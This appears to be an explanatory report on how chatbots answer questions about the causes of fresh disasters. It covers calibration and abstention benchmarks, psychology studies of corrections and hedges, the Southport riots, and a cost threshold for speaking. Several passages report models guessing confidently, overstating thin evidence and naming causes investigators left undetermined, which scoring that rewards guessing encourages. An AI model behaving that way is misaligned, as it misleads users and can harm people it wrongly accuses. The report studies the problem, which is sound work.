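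The experiment also showed that counting votes can rank the right explanation lower when only one agent finds it and the others agree on another. *LLM-as-an-Investigator* (2026), which describes a system for diagnosing problems through dialogue, similarly warns that a model can produce a suitable explanation and then fail to choose it.

Models sometimes treat a news article as explaining an event when the two only share a subject. *Building Social World Models with Large Language Models* (2026) used a model to match news articles to price changes on prediction markets, where people bet on future events. In one market, the estimated chance that the cryptocurrency Ethereum would reach $6,000 fell from 32% to 22.5%. The model attributed this largely to an article reporting that Ethereum's price was flat. It used the same article to explain changes in related markets, whichever way they had moved.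 A chatbot could make the same mistake with an article that reports vacancies at a forecast office but doesn't show that they affected a warning.

Forecasting is more promising. ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, collects models' probabilities on questions that nobody can answer yet, so the models can't have read the answers. It uses the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. In October 2025 the institute reported 0.101 for the best model and 0.081 for superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of prediction. It projected that models would match them around the end of 2026.

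AI systems can also forecast whether a final report will list a particular cause. For example, a model could give a 40% chance that investigators will blame maintenance. Models with data on how often each kind of failure happens might do quite well, especially compared with politicians who are quick to suspect sabotage after a power cut. But these forecasts predict what investigators will conclude, which may differ from the actual cause. American and Egyptian investigators reached opposite conclusions about EgyptAir Flight 990, so a forecaster would have needed to know which country's report to predict.

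There is moderate evidence that models can weigh explanations. They do well when someone gives them the documents and the options, and fairly well at predicting future events, but neither result shows that they can rank the causes of a crash that happened the night before.

### Knowing when the evidence is too thin

Chatbots now rarely decline questions about the news. In NewsGuard's tests, the share of questions they didn't answer fell from 31% in August 2024 to zero a year later, and the EBU recorded only 17 refusals among 3,113 questions. Many of the old refusals were useless, since the chatbot couldn't search and cited the date when its training data ended. But a chatbot that always answers will do so even when it lacks reliable information, and the chatbots NewsGuard tested became more likely to repeat falsehoods over the same year.

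Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, attribute this partly to how developers score models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that is only 10% sure therefore gains a tenth of a point on average by guessing, so developers who train and choose models by these scores favour models that guess. Kalai and colleagues propose announcing a penalty for wrong answers in advance. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses t/(1 − t), guessing raises the expected score only when the model's confidence is above t. A threshold of 80% gives the 4-point penalty suggested earlier for a wrong accusation.

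In an example OpenAI published with the paper, its older model o4-mini answered 24% of short factual questions correctly and 75% wrongly, and declined to answer 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and declined 52%. The older model did slightly better on accuracy, the usual measure, although it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers.

NewsGuard's monitors count a chatbot's refusal to answer as a failure. That makes sense for a claim somebody has already disproved, since the user needs to hear that it is false. But if developers trained chatbots to do well under the same rule on open questions, the chatbots would learn to guess.

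Training models to reason at length doesn't necessarily help them know when not to answer. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko et al., 2025) tested 20 models on questions without a good answer, including some with false premises and some whose answers nobody knows. Extra training in step-by-step reasoning made models 24% worse, on average, at recognising when to decline. Those models are old now, but developers have relied heavily on this kind of training since.

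Calibration also varies from task to task. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions from January 2025, the leading models of that time got fewer than one in ten right while often reporting high confidence. Models' forecasting results show that they can be much better calibrated. So a developer can't assume that a chatbot's stated confidence about a disaster is reliable just because it was reliable about elections or interest rates.

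*Not Until the Evidence Says So* (2026) comes closest to testing this on accidents. It gives models evidence from official investigations and scores them on whether they name the cause and whether they claim more than the evidence establishes. In one case, a small plane failed to climb on two take-offs and hit trees on the third. A later test found a weak engine cylinder, but nobody had supervised the test, and the maintenance records were unavailable. A careful investigator would mention the cylinder without calling it the cause.

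Gemini 3.8 Flash, a recent model, gave the official cause in 84% of cases, but 91% of its answers presented as established something that the evidence only suggested. It gave a definite cause in 17 of the 41 cases where investigators had left the cause undetermined. With so few cases, the true rate for such cases could be anywhere from about 28% to 57%.

These results fit a model that guesses causes well but labels its guesses poorly. The task would probably be harder in the first week after a disaster, because the model would have news reports instead of investigators' evidence. Some of the official reports may also have been in the model's training data, in which case the 84% overstates its ability. A chatbot told that a crash happened yesterday might be more cautious than one given a complete file, but nobody has checked.

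One test closely measures whether models know when to stop, several others measure it indirectly, and models do poorly on nearly all of them. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants a chatbot to give measured estimates straight away, because an estimate is useful only if its stated confidence is reliable. Developers may be able to fix the failure, since it seems to come largely from what they reward.

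### A test on real disasters

No published test seems to compare what chatbots write about the causes of recent disasters with what inquiries later find. The study of early explanations outlined above would already save chatbots' answers and compare them with the final reports. Researchers would need to add four things to that study to test the chatbots themselves.

1. Ask every chatbot what caused the event, whether particular suspected causes contributed, and who was at fault. Ask each question neutrally, in a form that assumes the answer, and in the local language.
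2. Save the pages the chatbot retrieved for each answer.
3. Record how confident each claim sounds.
4. Have experienced investigators read only the saved pages and judge how well they supported each claim.

The investigators' judgement matters because scoring claims only against the final report would favour lucky guesses. A chatbot that blamed a loose wire on the day the *Dali* hit the bridge would have matched the NTSB's eventual finding without any evidence for it. Another might have reported that experts had raised dirty fuel as a possible cause, which was a fair summary of that day's coverage even though tests later ruled out the fuel.

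The penalty for errors would decide which chatbot came first. Suppose three chatbots each face 100 questions about causes.

| Chatbot | Right | Wrong | Declined | Usual score | Score if an error costs 4 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always names a cause | 60 | 40 | 0 | 60 | −100 |
| Names one only on strong evidence | 46 | 4 | 50 | 46 | 30 |
| Always declines | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |

The reckless chatbot ranks first under the usual score but last with the penalty. A chatbot that declines every question would then rank second, so the researchers should also publish how many questions each chatbot answered. They should report separately on disasters whose cause the inquiry couldn't determine, because declining was correct in those cases. If a chatbot gives probabilities, they can check its calibration directly. For example, roughly 70% of the claims it rated at about 70% should turn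 out to be true.

The test also needs a comparison with an experienced reporter who has an hour to read the same pages. If the reporter made as many mistakes as the chatbot, the early evidence would be mostly to blame. If the reporter made half as many, developers would know that the chatbot had problems to fix.

By the time the final reports appear, companies will have replaced the chatbots. A quicker test could use past disasters whose final reports came out after a model's training ended, and limit the model's search to news archived in the first week. *Before the Action* (2026) instead builds test questions from safety investigation reports by separating the facts from the agency's analysis and showing the model only the facts. This would take less work than searching archives, but it would also be easier for the model, because investigators choose which facts to include after learning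 which ones matter.

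## What early claims, hedges and silence do to readers

Deducting four points for a wrong answer on a test implies that an error does four times as much harm as a right answer does good. Nobody has measured that ratio for disasters, but psychologists have measured how readers respond to hedged claims and to explanations that are later withdrawn. The riots after a 2024 stabbing in England offer some evidence of what happens when officials withhold information.

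### The warehouse fire

In the early 1990s Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert, psychologists at the University of Michigan, gave students a series of short messages about a warehouse fire. The students read early on that a closet near where the fire started contained oil paint and gas cylinders. Some later read that the closet had been empty. All then answered ten questions that required them to draw conclusions, such as what could have caused the explosions. The researchers counted the answers that relied on the paint, the gas or somebody's carelessness.

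*Correcting Causal Explanations in Memory* (Johnson and Seifert, 1993) reports that students who never saw the correction gave an average of 3.88 such answers. Those who saw it gave 3.40, not significantly fewer, although 80% of them remembered it. A third group, who read only that a shop across the street sold paint and gas, gave 1.13. So to mislead people, the false detail had to explain the fire, not just bring paint and gas to mind.

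When the researchers asked outright what was responsible for the fire, only 13% of all the students named the paint and gas. People can apparently answer a direct question correctly and still reason from the withdrawn cause. A reader who knows that tests found no problem with the *Dali*'s fuel might still think its owners bought cheap fuel.

In a second experiment, with 81 students, some of those who read the correction also got another explanation.

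| What students read | Average answers relying on paint and gas |
|---|---|
| Paint and gas in the closet, with no correction | 4.32 |
| Paint and gas, then that the closet had been empty | 4.14 |
| The same correction, plus a find of petrol-soaked rags that suggested arson | 2.60 |
| The arson evidence only, with no mention of paint and gas | 2.10 |

Telling readers only that the first cause was wrong did almost nothing, while giving them a replacement cause removed most of the first claim's effect. This makes an early claim hard to correct, because investigators can often rule out a cause long before they can name another. After the Air India crash, tests cleared the locking mechanism of the fuel switch while it was still unknown who or what had moved the switches.

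Correcting a false claim quickly may not help much. In *Sources of the Continued Influence Effect* (1994), Johnson and Seifert found that students who read a correction right after a false cause relied on that cause as often as students who read the correction later.

Later researchers have repeated the experiment with mixed results. Connor Desai and Reimers (2018), in *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures*, ran four online versions with the same story. A bare correction significantly reduced reliance on the paint and gas in two of them. A replacement cause did so in both versions that included one, although the evidence that it worked better than a bare correction was weak. Unexpectedly, people who first read about the paint and gas in the correction mentioned them about as often as people who had also read the original claim.

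A chatbot that volunteers "there is no evidence of a bomb" may give the idea to someone who hasn't heard the rumour. Repeating the rumour in a correction seems to help people who have already heard it. *Real-time processing of misinformation and its correction* reports that a correction worked better when it reminded readers of the original claim. A chatbot can usually tell whether a user has heard the rumour, because those who have tend to ask about it.

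Falsehoods that have been corrected have a small lasting effect on average. *A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Continued Influence of Misinformation* (Walter and Tukachinsky, 2020) combined 32 studies with 6,527 participants and found a correlation of 0.05 between having read the corrected falsehood and still being influenced by it. It also found that corrections work less well when the falsehood came from a credible source, when people had met it several times, or when time had passed. First accounts of a disaster often meet all three conditions.

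A review of 75 studies by Chan and Albarracín was more pessimistic about corrections, concluding that attempts to debunk false claims about science had, on average, failed. Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025) object in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation* that this result came from averaging two different kinds of effect. Experimenters can compare corrected readers with people who saw only the falsehood, which measures how much the correction helped, or with people who never saw it, which measures how much damage remains. In a reply, Chan and Albarracín (2025) defend combining the studies. The warehouse results fit Butler's account better, since corrections there mostly helped a little and rarely undid all the damage.

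Most of this evidence comes from invented stories in which readers had nothing at stake. *Executive function and the continued influence of misinformation* gives a real example from Australia, where some people kept believing that arson had caused the 2019-2020 bushfires after others had debunked the claim. Political loyalty may explain much of that. *Did he or didn't he?* reports mixed evidence on false claims about individuals. Participants read 27 statements about a man called John, including an accusation such as an affair with his best friend's wife. Some of them later read that the accusation had been withdrawn. These findings may be little comfort to someone whom strangers wrongly accuse of crashing an aircraft, because threats and abuse can arrive before any correction does.

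### What a range or a hedge does to trust

A speaker can attach a warning to a risky early claim. Scientists and officials have often avoided doing so because they feared that admitting uncertainty would reduce the public's trust in them. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) tested whether it does in five experiments with 5,780 people.

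In the first, 1,122 people read a short text containing one figure: the number of unemployed people in Britain, the number of tigers in India, or the rise in global temperature since 1880. A third saw only the figure. Another third also saw a range, such as "minimum 1,413,000 to maximum 1,555,000". The rest read that the figure was somewhat uncertain and could be somewhat higher or lower. All of them then rated their trust from 1 to 7.

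| Version | Trust in the number | Trust in the report's writers |
|---|---|---|
| Figure only | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| Figure with a range | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| Figure with a verbal warning | 3.51 | 4.19 |

The small drop in trust caused by the range was not statistically significant in this experiment, but it was when the researchers pooled four experiments. In the pooled results, the verbal warning reduced trust in the number more than three times as much as the range did. In October 2019, the researchers showed some visitors to the BBC News website an unemployment rate of 3.9% with a range of 3.7% to 4.1%. These readers trusted the figure and the statisticians about as much as readers who saw no range.

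However, it may be sensible for readers to trust a figure less when they are told only that it could be "somewhat higher or lower", because the phrase gives them almost no idea how wrong the figure might be. In the experiments, doubling or halving the range hardly changed how uncertain readers thought the number was, and adding only the word "estimated" had no detectable effect. A chatbot that adds "reportedly" or "estimated" to a sentence about a fresh disaster therefore probably doesn't alert readers to the uncertainty.

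A range works better for the effect of warming on rainfall than for a claim that staff cuts killed someone. The effect of weather attribution on readers' beliefs is less clear. Van der Bles and colleagues found that people reacted to uncertainty about global temperature much as they did to uncertainty about tigers. In an American survey experiment by Zuhad Hai and Rebecca Perlman (2022), Democrats responded well to a politician who linked extreme weather to climate change and Republicans responded badly, so the same statement can raise one group's trust and lower another's. In a 2025 survey of 71,922 people in 68 countries, Viktoria Cologna and colleagues found that those who attributed extreme weather to climate change were more likely to support climate policies. But people who already worry about climate change are also quicker to see its effects in a storm, so the survey doesn't show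 that hearing an attribution changes anyone's mind.

### Hedged answers from chatbots

People give a chatbot's claims a fair amount of weight even when those claims are wrong. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), assistants that argued for a wrong answer won people's agreement 29% of the time and moved their confidence 29 percentage points towards it.

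Hedging reduces this effect but doesn't remove it. In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Most of them could see answers from a made-up AI search engine, which was wrong on four of the eight. For one group, half the answers began with a phrase like "I'm not sure, but". The researchers placed these hedges at random, so hedged answers were no more likely to be wrong. This group still got 73% of the questions right, compared with 64% for people who saw the AI's answers without hedges. People who saw no AI answers got 74%, but that comparison may not apply to AI that is wrong less often.

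The results are more useful when divided by whether the AI was right.

| Share of people's final answers that were correct | AI was wrong | AI was right |
|---|---|---|
| No AI answer | 64.7% | 77.9% |
| AI answer without a hedge | 43.6% | 92.2% |
| AI answer with a first-person hedge | 52.0% | 89.2% |

A wrong answer without a hedge lowered accuracy by about 21 points, and one with a first-person hedge lowered it by about 13, so the hedge prevented roughly 40% of the loss. Hedging a right answer reduced its benefit by about a fifth. Impersonal hedges such as "it's not clear, but" had weaker effects overall. People who saw first-person hedges were also less willing to use the system again, which gives a company a commercial reason to leave them out.

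Evidence is mixed on whether matching hedges to a model's uncertainty helps readers judge its answers. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) found that people overestimated the accuracy of a model's normal answers, and that longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers matched the wording to the model's internal confidence, people became better at judging which answers to believe. *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026) asked 210 people to judge an AI's moves in a puzzle, and found that hedged messages generally helped them tell right moves from wrong ones. But when the model's measured uncertainty decided where to hedge, people accepted fewer correct moves without a similar gain in telling right from wrong.

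Models have also tended to hedge too little. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) found in *Relying on the Unreliable* that 47% of the answers models of that time gave confidently were wrong. They traced part of the problem to training on the preferences of people who tended to mark down uncertain answers. Those models are old, but users' liking for confident answers is still a problem for developers who rely on their ratings.

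Links to sources can't fully replace hedges. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), summarising earlier experiments, notes that access to sources may help people spot wrong answers, but citations can also increase trust when they barely support the claim. After a disaster, a link to an article about vacancies at a forecast office could make "the cuts caused the deaths" look well supported to anyone who doesn't open it.

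### Silence after Southport

On Monday 29 July 2024, a 17-year-old attacked a children's dance class with a knife in Southport, north-west England, killing three girls. Although this was a crime, people asked who did it and why, as they do after a crash. Police arrested the suspect at once. Full Fact (2024) explained that reporting restrictions kept his name out of the news because of his age.

People online soon gave the attacker a false name, "Ali Al-Shakati", and claimed he was Muslim or Syrian or had recently crossed the Channel in a small boat. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *From rumours to riots* describes one post with the name that had more than 1.4 million views by 31 July. On 30 July, the day after the attack, far-right networks began organising protests, including one on the street of Southport's mosque. That protest became a riot the same evening, and over the following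 week rioters attacked mosques, police and hotels housing asylum seekers in towns across England.

Merseyside Police announced that the name was wrong, but the law prevented them from giving the right one. In the warehouse experiments, corrections that offered no alternative had little effect.

Several official reviews criticised the lack of information. Jonathan Hall, who reviews the UK's terrorism laws, warned of the dangers of an "information vacuum", as Iqbal reported in The Spectator, and said the authorities should "level with" the public as far as possible. In April 2025 the House of Commons Home Affairs Committee concluded that the lack of published information had allowed misinformation to grow, but said nobody could determine whether publishing more would have prevented the disorder.

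The police inspectorate, HMICFRS, looked at the police and social media in a review the home secretary had ordered that September (HMICFRS, *Police forces must be better prepared to tackle future instances*). Its head, Andy Cooke, said false posts had helped fuel the disorder and stayed online too long (LBC, *‘No proper answer’*, 2025). Police chiefs replied that they "cannot and should not regulate social media" (Jacques, *Police ill-equipped to tackle impact of online content during serious disorder*, 2025). The analysts Manzi and Rose put more of the responsibility on the platforms, which they said had been slow to limit the false claims (*What the UK riots taught us about social media failure*, 2025).

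Earlier disclosure might not have stopped the riots. The rumours concerned things the authorities already knew, so a fuller statement on the first evening could have contradicted them directly. But the police had said that day that the suspect was born in Cardiff, and the story about the small boat spread anyway. On 1 August a judge allowed the media to name him as Axel Rudakubana, and some of the worst riots came that weekend. His parents had come from Rwanda, so people who wanted to blame immigration could still do so. Wastell, in *The state's Southport narrative is crumbling*, is among the commentators who doubt that the official account explains the unrest.

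In May 2025 a driver hit dozens of people at a football parade in Liverpool. Within hours, the same police force announced that it had arrested a 53-year-old white British man, and no riots followed. This is weak evidence that disclosure prevents riots, since a white British suspect gave nobody a pretext for attacking a mosque. In the earlier case, a fuller statement would probably have slowed the spread of the false name and might have made the first riot smaller, but it seems unlikely to have prevented the others.

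Southport is even weaker support for having a chatbot speak, because the officials who kept quiet knew the answer, while a chatbot would have been guessing. But a chatbot that refused to discuss the attack would have withheld facts that were already public. It could have told users that the police had rejected the name circulating online, that the suspect was born in Cardiff, and that the law restricted naming him because he was 17. Telling people why a fact is missing gives them an explanation other than a cover-up.

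### One model and many private answers

When a chatbot names the wrong cause of a disaster, everyone who asks it may get the same wrong answer. Suppose 1,000 reporters work independently and each has a 10% chance of naming the wrong cause. About 100 will get it wrong, and their readers can easily find others who disagree. If everyone instead asks one model with the same 10% chance of error, there is a 10% chance that all of them are misled. The average number of wrong answers is the same, but when the model is wrong, people won't notice the error by comparing answers with a friend.

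Answers from one model are likely to agree with each other more than a country's newspapers do, even though reporters often quote the same officials and a model's answers vary with the wording of the question. If the model wrongly names someone, it also matters to that person how many people see the name at once.

A chatbot's errors are also harder to correct than a newspaper's. A newspaper can amend an article, and anyone who opens it later sees the amended version. A chatbot's answer in a private conversation stays unchanged in the user's history, and the user usually has no reason to ask again. If two million people ask about a crash in the first two days and 200,000 ask in the following week, a developer who fixes the error after two days protects only the 200,000. Public replies, such as Grok's on X, are easier to correct because other users can answer them and the company can post a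 correction underneath.

A developer could send a correction to everyone who received a wrong answer from its chatbot. Walter and Tukachinsky found that corrections work better when they come from the source of the original falsehood, so a message from the chatbot might be more effective than a newspaper's fact-check. But the developer would have to search private conversations to find the error, which many users would dislike, and it would be drawing attention to its own mistakes. Sending a correction would be most worthwhile when the chatbot had accused a named person.

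Using one model for everybody does have an advantage. Once the developer fixes an error, nearly everyone who asks afterward can get the better answer, whereas old news stories with the same error may circulate for years.

### A threshold for speaking

These costs can be put into a simple rule. Let W be the harm from stating a claim that turns out to be false, S the harm from staying silent about one that turns out to be true, and p the probability that the claim is true. Speaking does harm only if the claim is false, so its expected cost is (1 − p)W. Silence does harm only if the claim is true, so its expected cost is pS. Speaking is better when:

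(1 − p)W < pS

Rearranging gives:

p > W / (W + S)

| Claim | W | S | Speak when p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| A named pilot crashed the aircraft deliberately | 9 | 1 | 0.9 |
| A postponed repair contributed to a bridge collapse | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| The town's water supply is making people ill | 1 | 4 | 0.2 |

The harms in the table are only illustrations. A false claim about the pilot could ruin his family's lives, while readers lose little by waiting. The water case is like Walkerton, where people kept drinking the water for days after a laboratory had found contamination. A mistaken warning makes residents boil some water unnecessarily, but many may become ill if the water is contaminated and nobody warns them, so a 20% chance of contamination is enough to justify a warning.

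Nobody can precisely measure the harm of a false accusation (W) or of silence (S), but precision matters less when one is much larger than the other. If a false accusation is 4 to 19 times as harmful as silence, the probability threshold for making the accusation is between 0.8 and 0.95. A model that assigns the accusation a 60% probability of being true should stay silent anywhere in that range.

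Errors in p can do more damage. Suppose a model is 92% confident that the pilot was responsible, which is just above the threshold, but only 75% of the claims it makes with that confidence are true. Speaking then has an expected harm of 0.25 × 9 = 2.25, and silence only 0.75. An overconfident model that followed the rule would therefore choose the option that was three times as harmful. Models have judged the limits of their evidence poorly, so a developer should either set the threshold for accusations higher than the one the formula gives or not base the decision on the model's own estimate.

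The rule also allows only two options, and in practice a model can give a qualified answer. The obvious version is to make the accusation with a hedge in front. If a hedge works as it did in the medical experiment, it cuts the harm of a false accusation by 40%, from 9 to 5.4, and loses a fifth of the benefit of a true one. Speaking with a hedge then beats silence when:

p > 5.4 / (5.4 + 0.8) ≈ 0.87

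So adding "I'm not sure, but" lowers the confidence needed to publish an accusation only from 0.90 to 0.87. The medical questions were very different from accusations, and a better hedge might lower it further. But readers would have to discount the claim far more heavily before it was safe to publish a suspicion held with 60% confidence.

A better way to qualify the answer is to change the claim itself. "The fuel switches moved, and nobody has established who or what moved them" contains no accusation, and its first half is close to certain. Some readers will still suspect the pilots, so W isn't zero, but it is much smaller than if the answer named someone. The rule works best when a model applies it separately to each claim it might make about the crash.

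It also leaves out time. S is the harm from never speaking, and a day's delay usually does much less. Suppose p, the chance that the pilot did it, is 0.92, investigators will publish the cockpit recording's contents tomorrow, and silence does its harm evenly over a month. Speaking tonight has an expected harm of 0.08 × 9 = 0.72, while waiting a day does about 0.03, so waiting is better even though p is above the threshold. With contaminated water, though, most of the harm from silence may come in that one day.

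Finally, the formula adds up harms that fall on different people. A false accusation mainly harms the pilot's family, while the harm from silence is spread thinly over everyone who wanted to know. A developer who adds these together could justify almost any accusation if enough readers were curious. Most people would reject that reasoning when the accused is a private individual, but would be more willing to accept it for a government department, which can answer its critics and has no family to harm.
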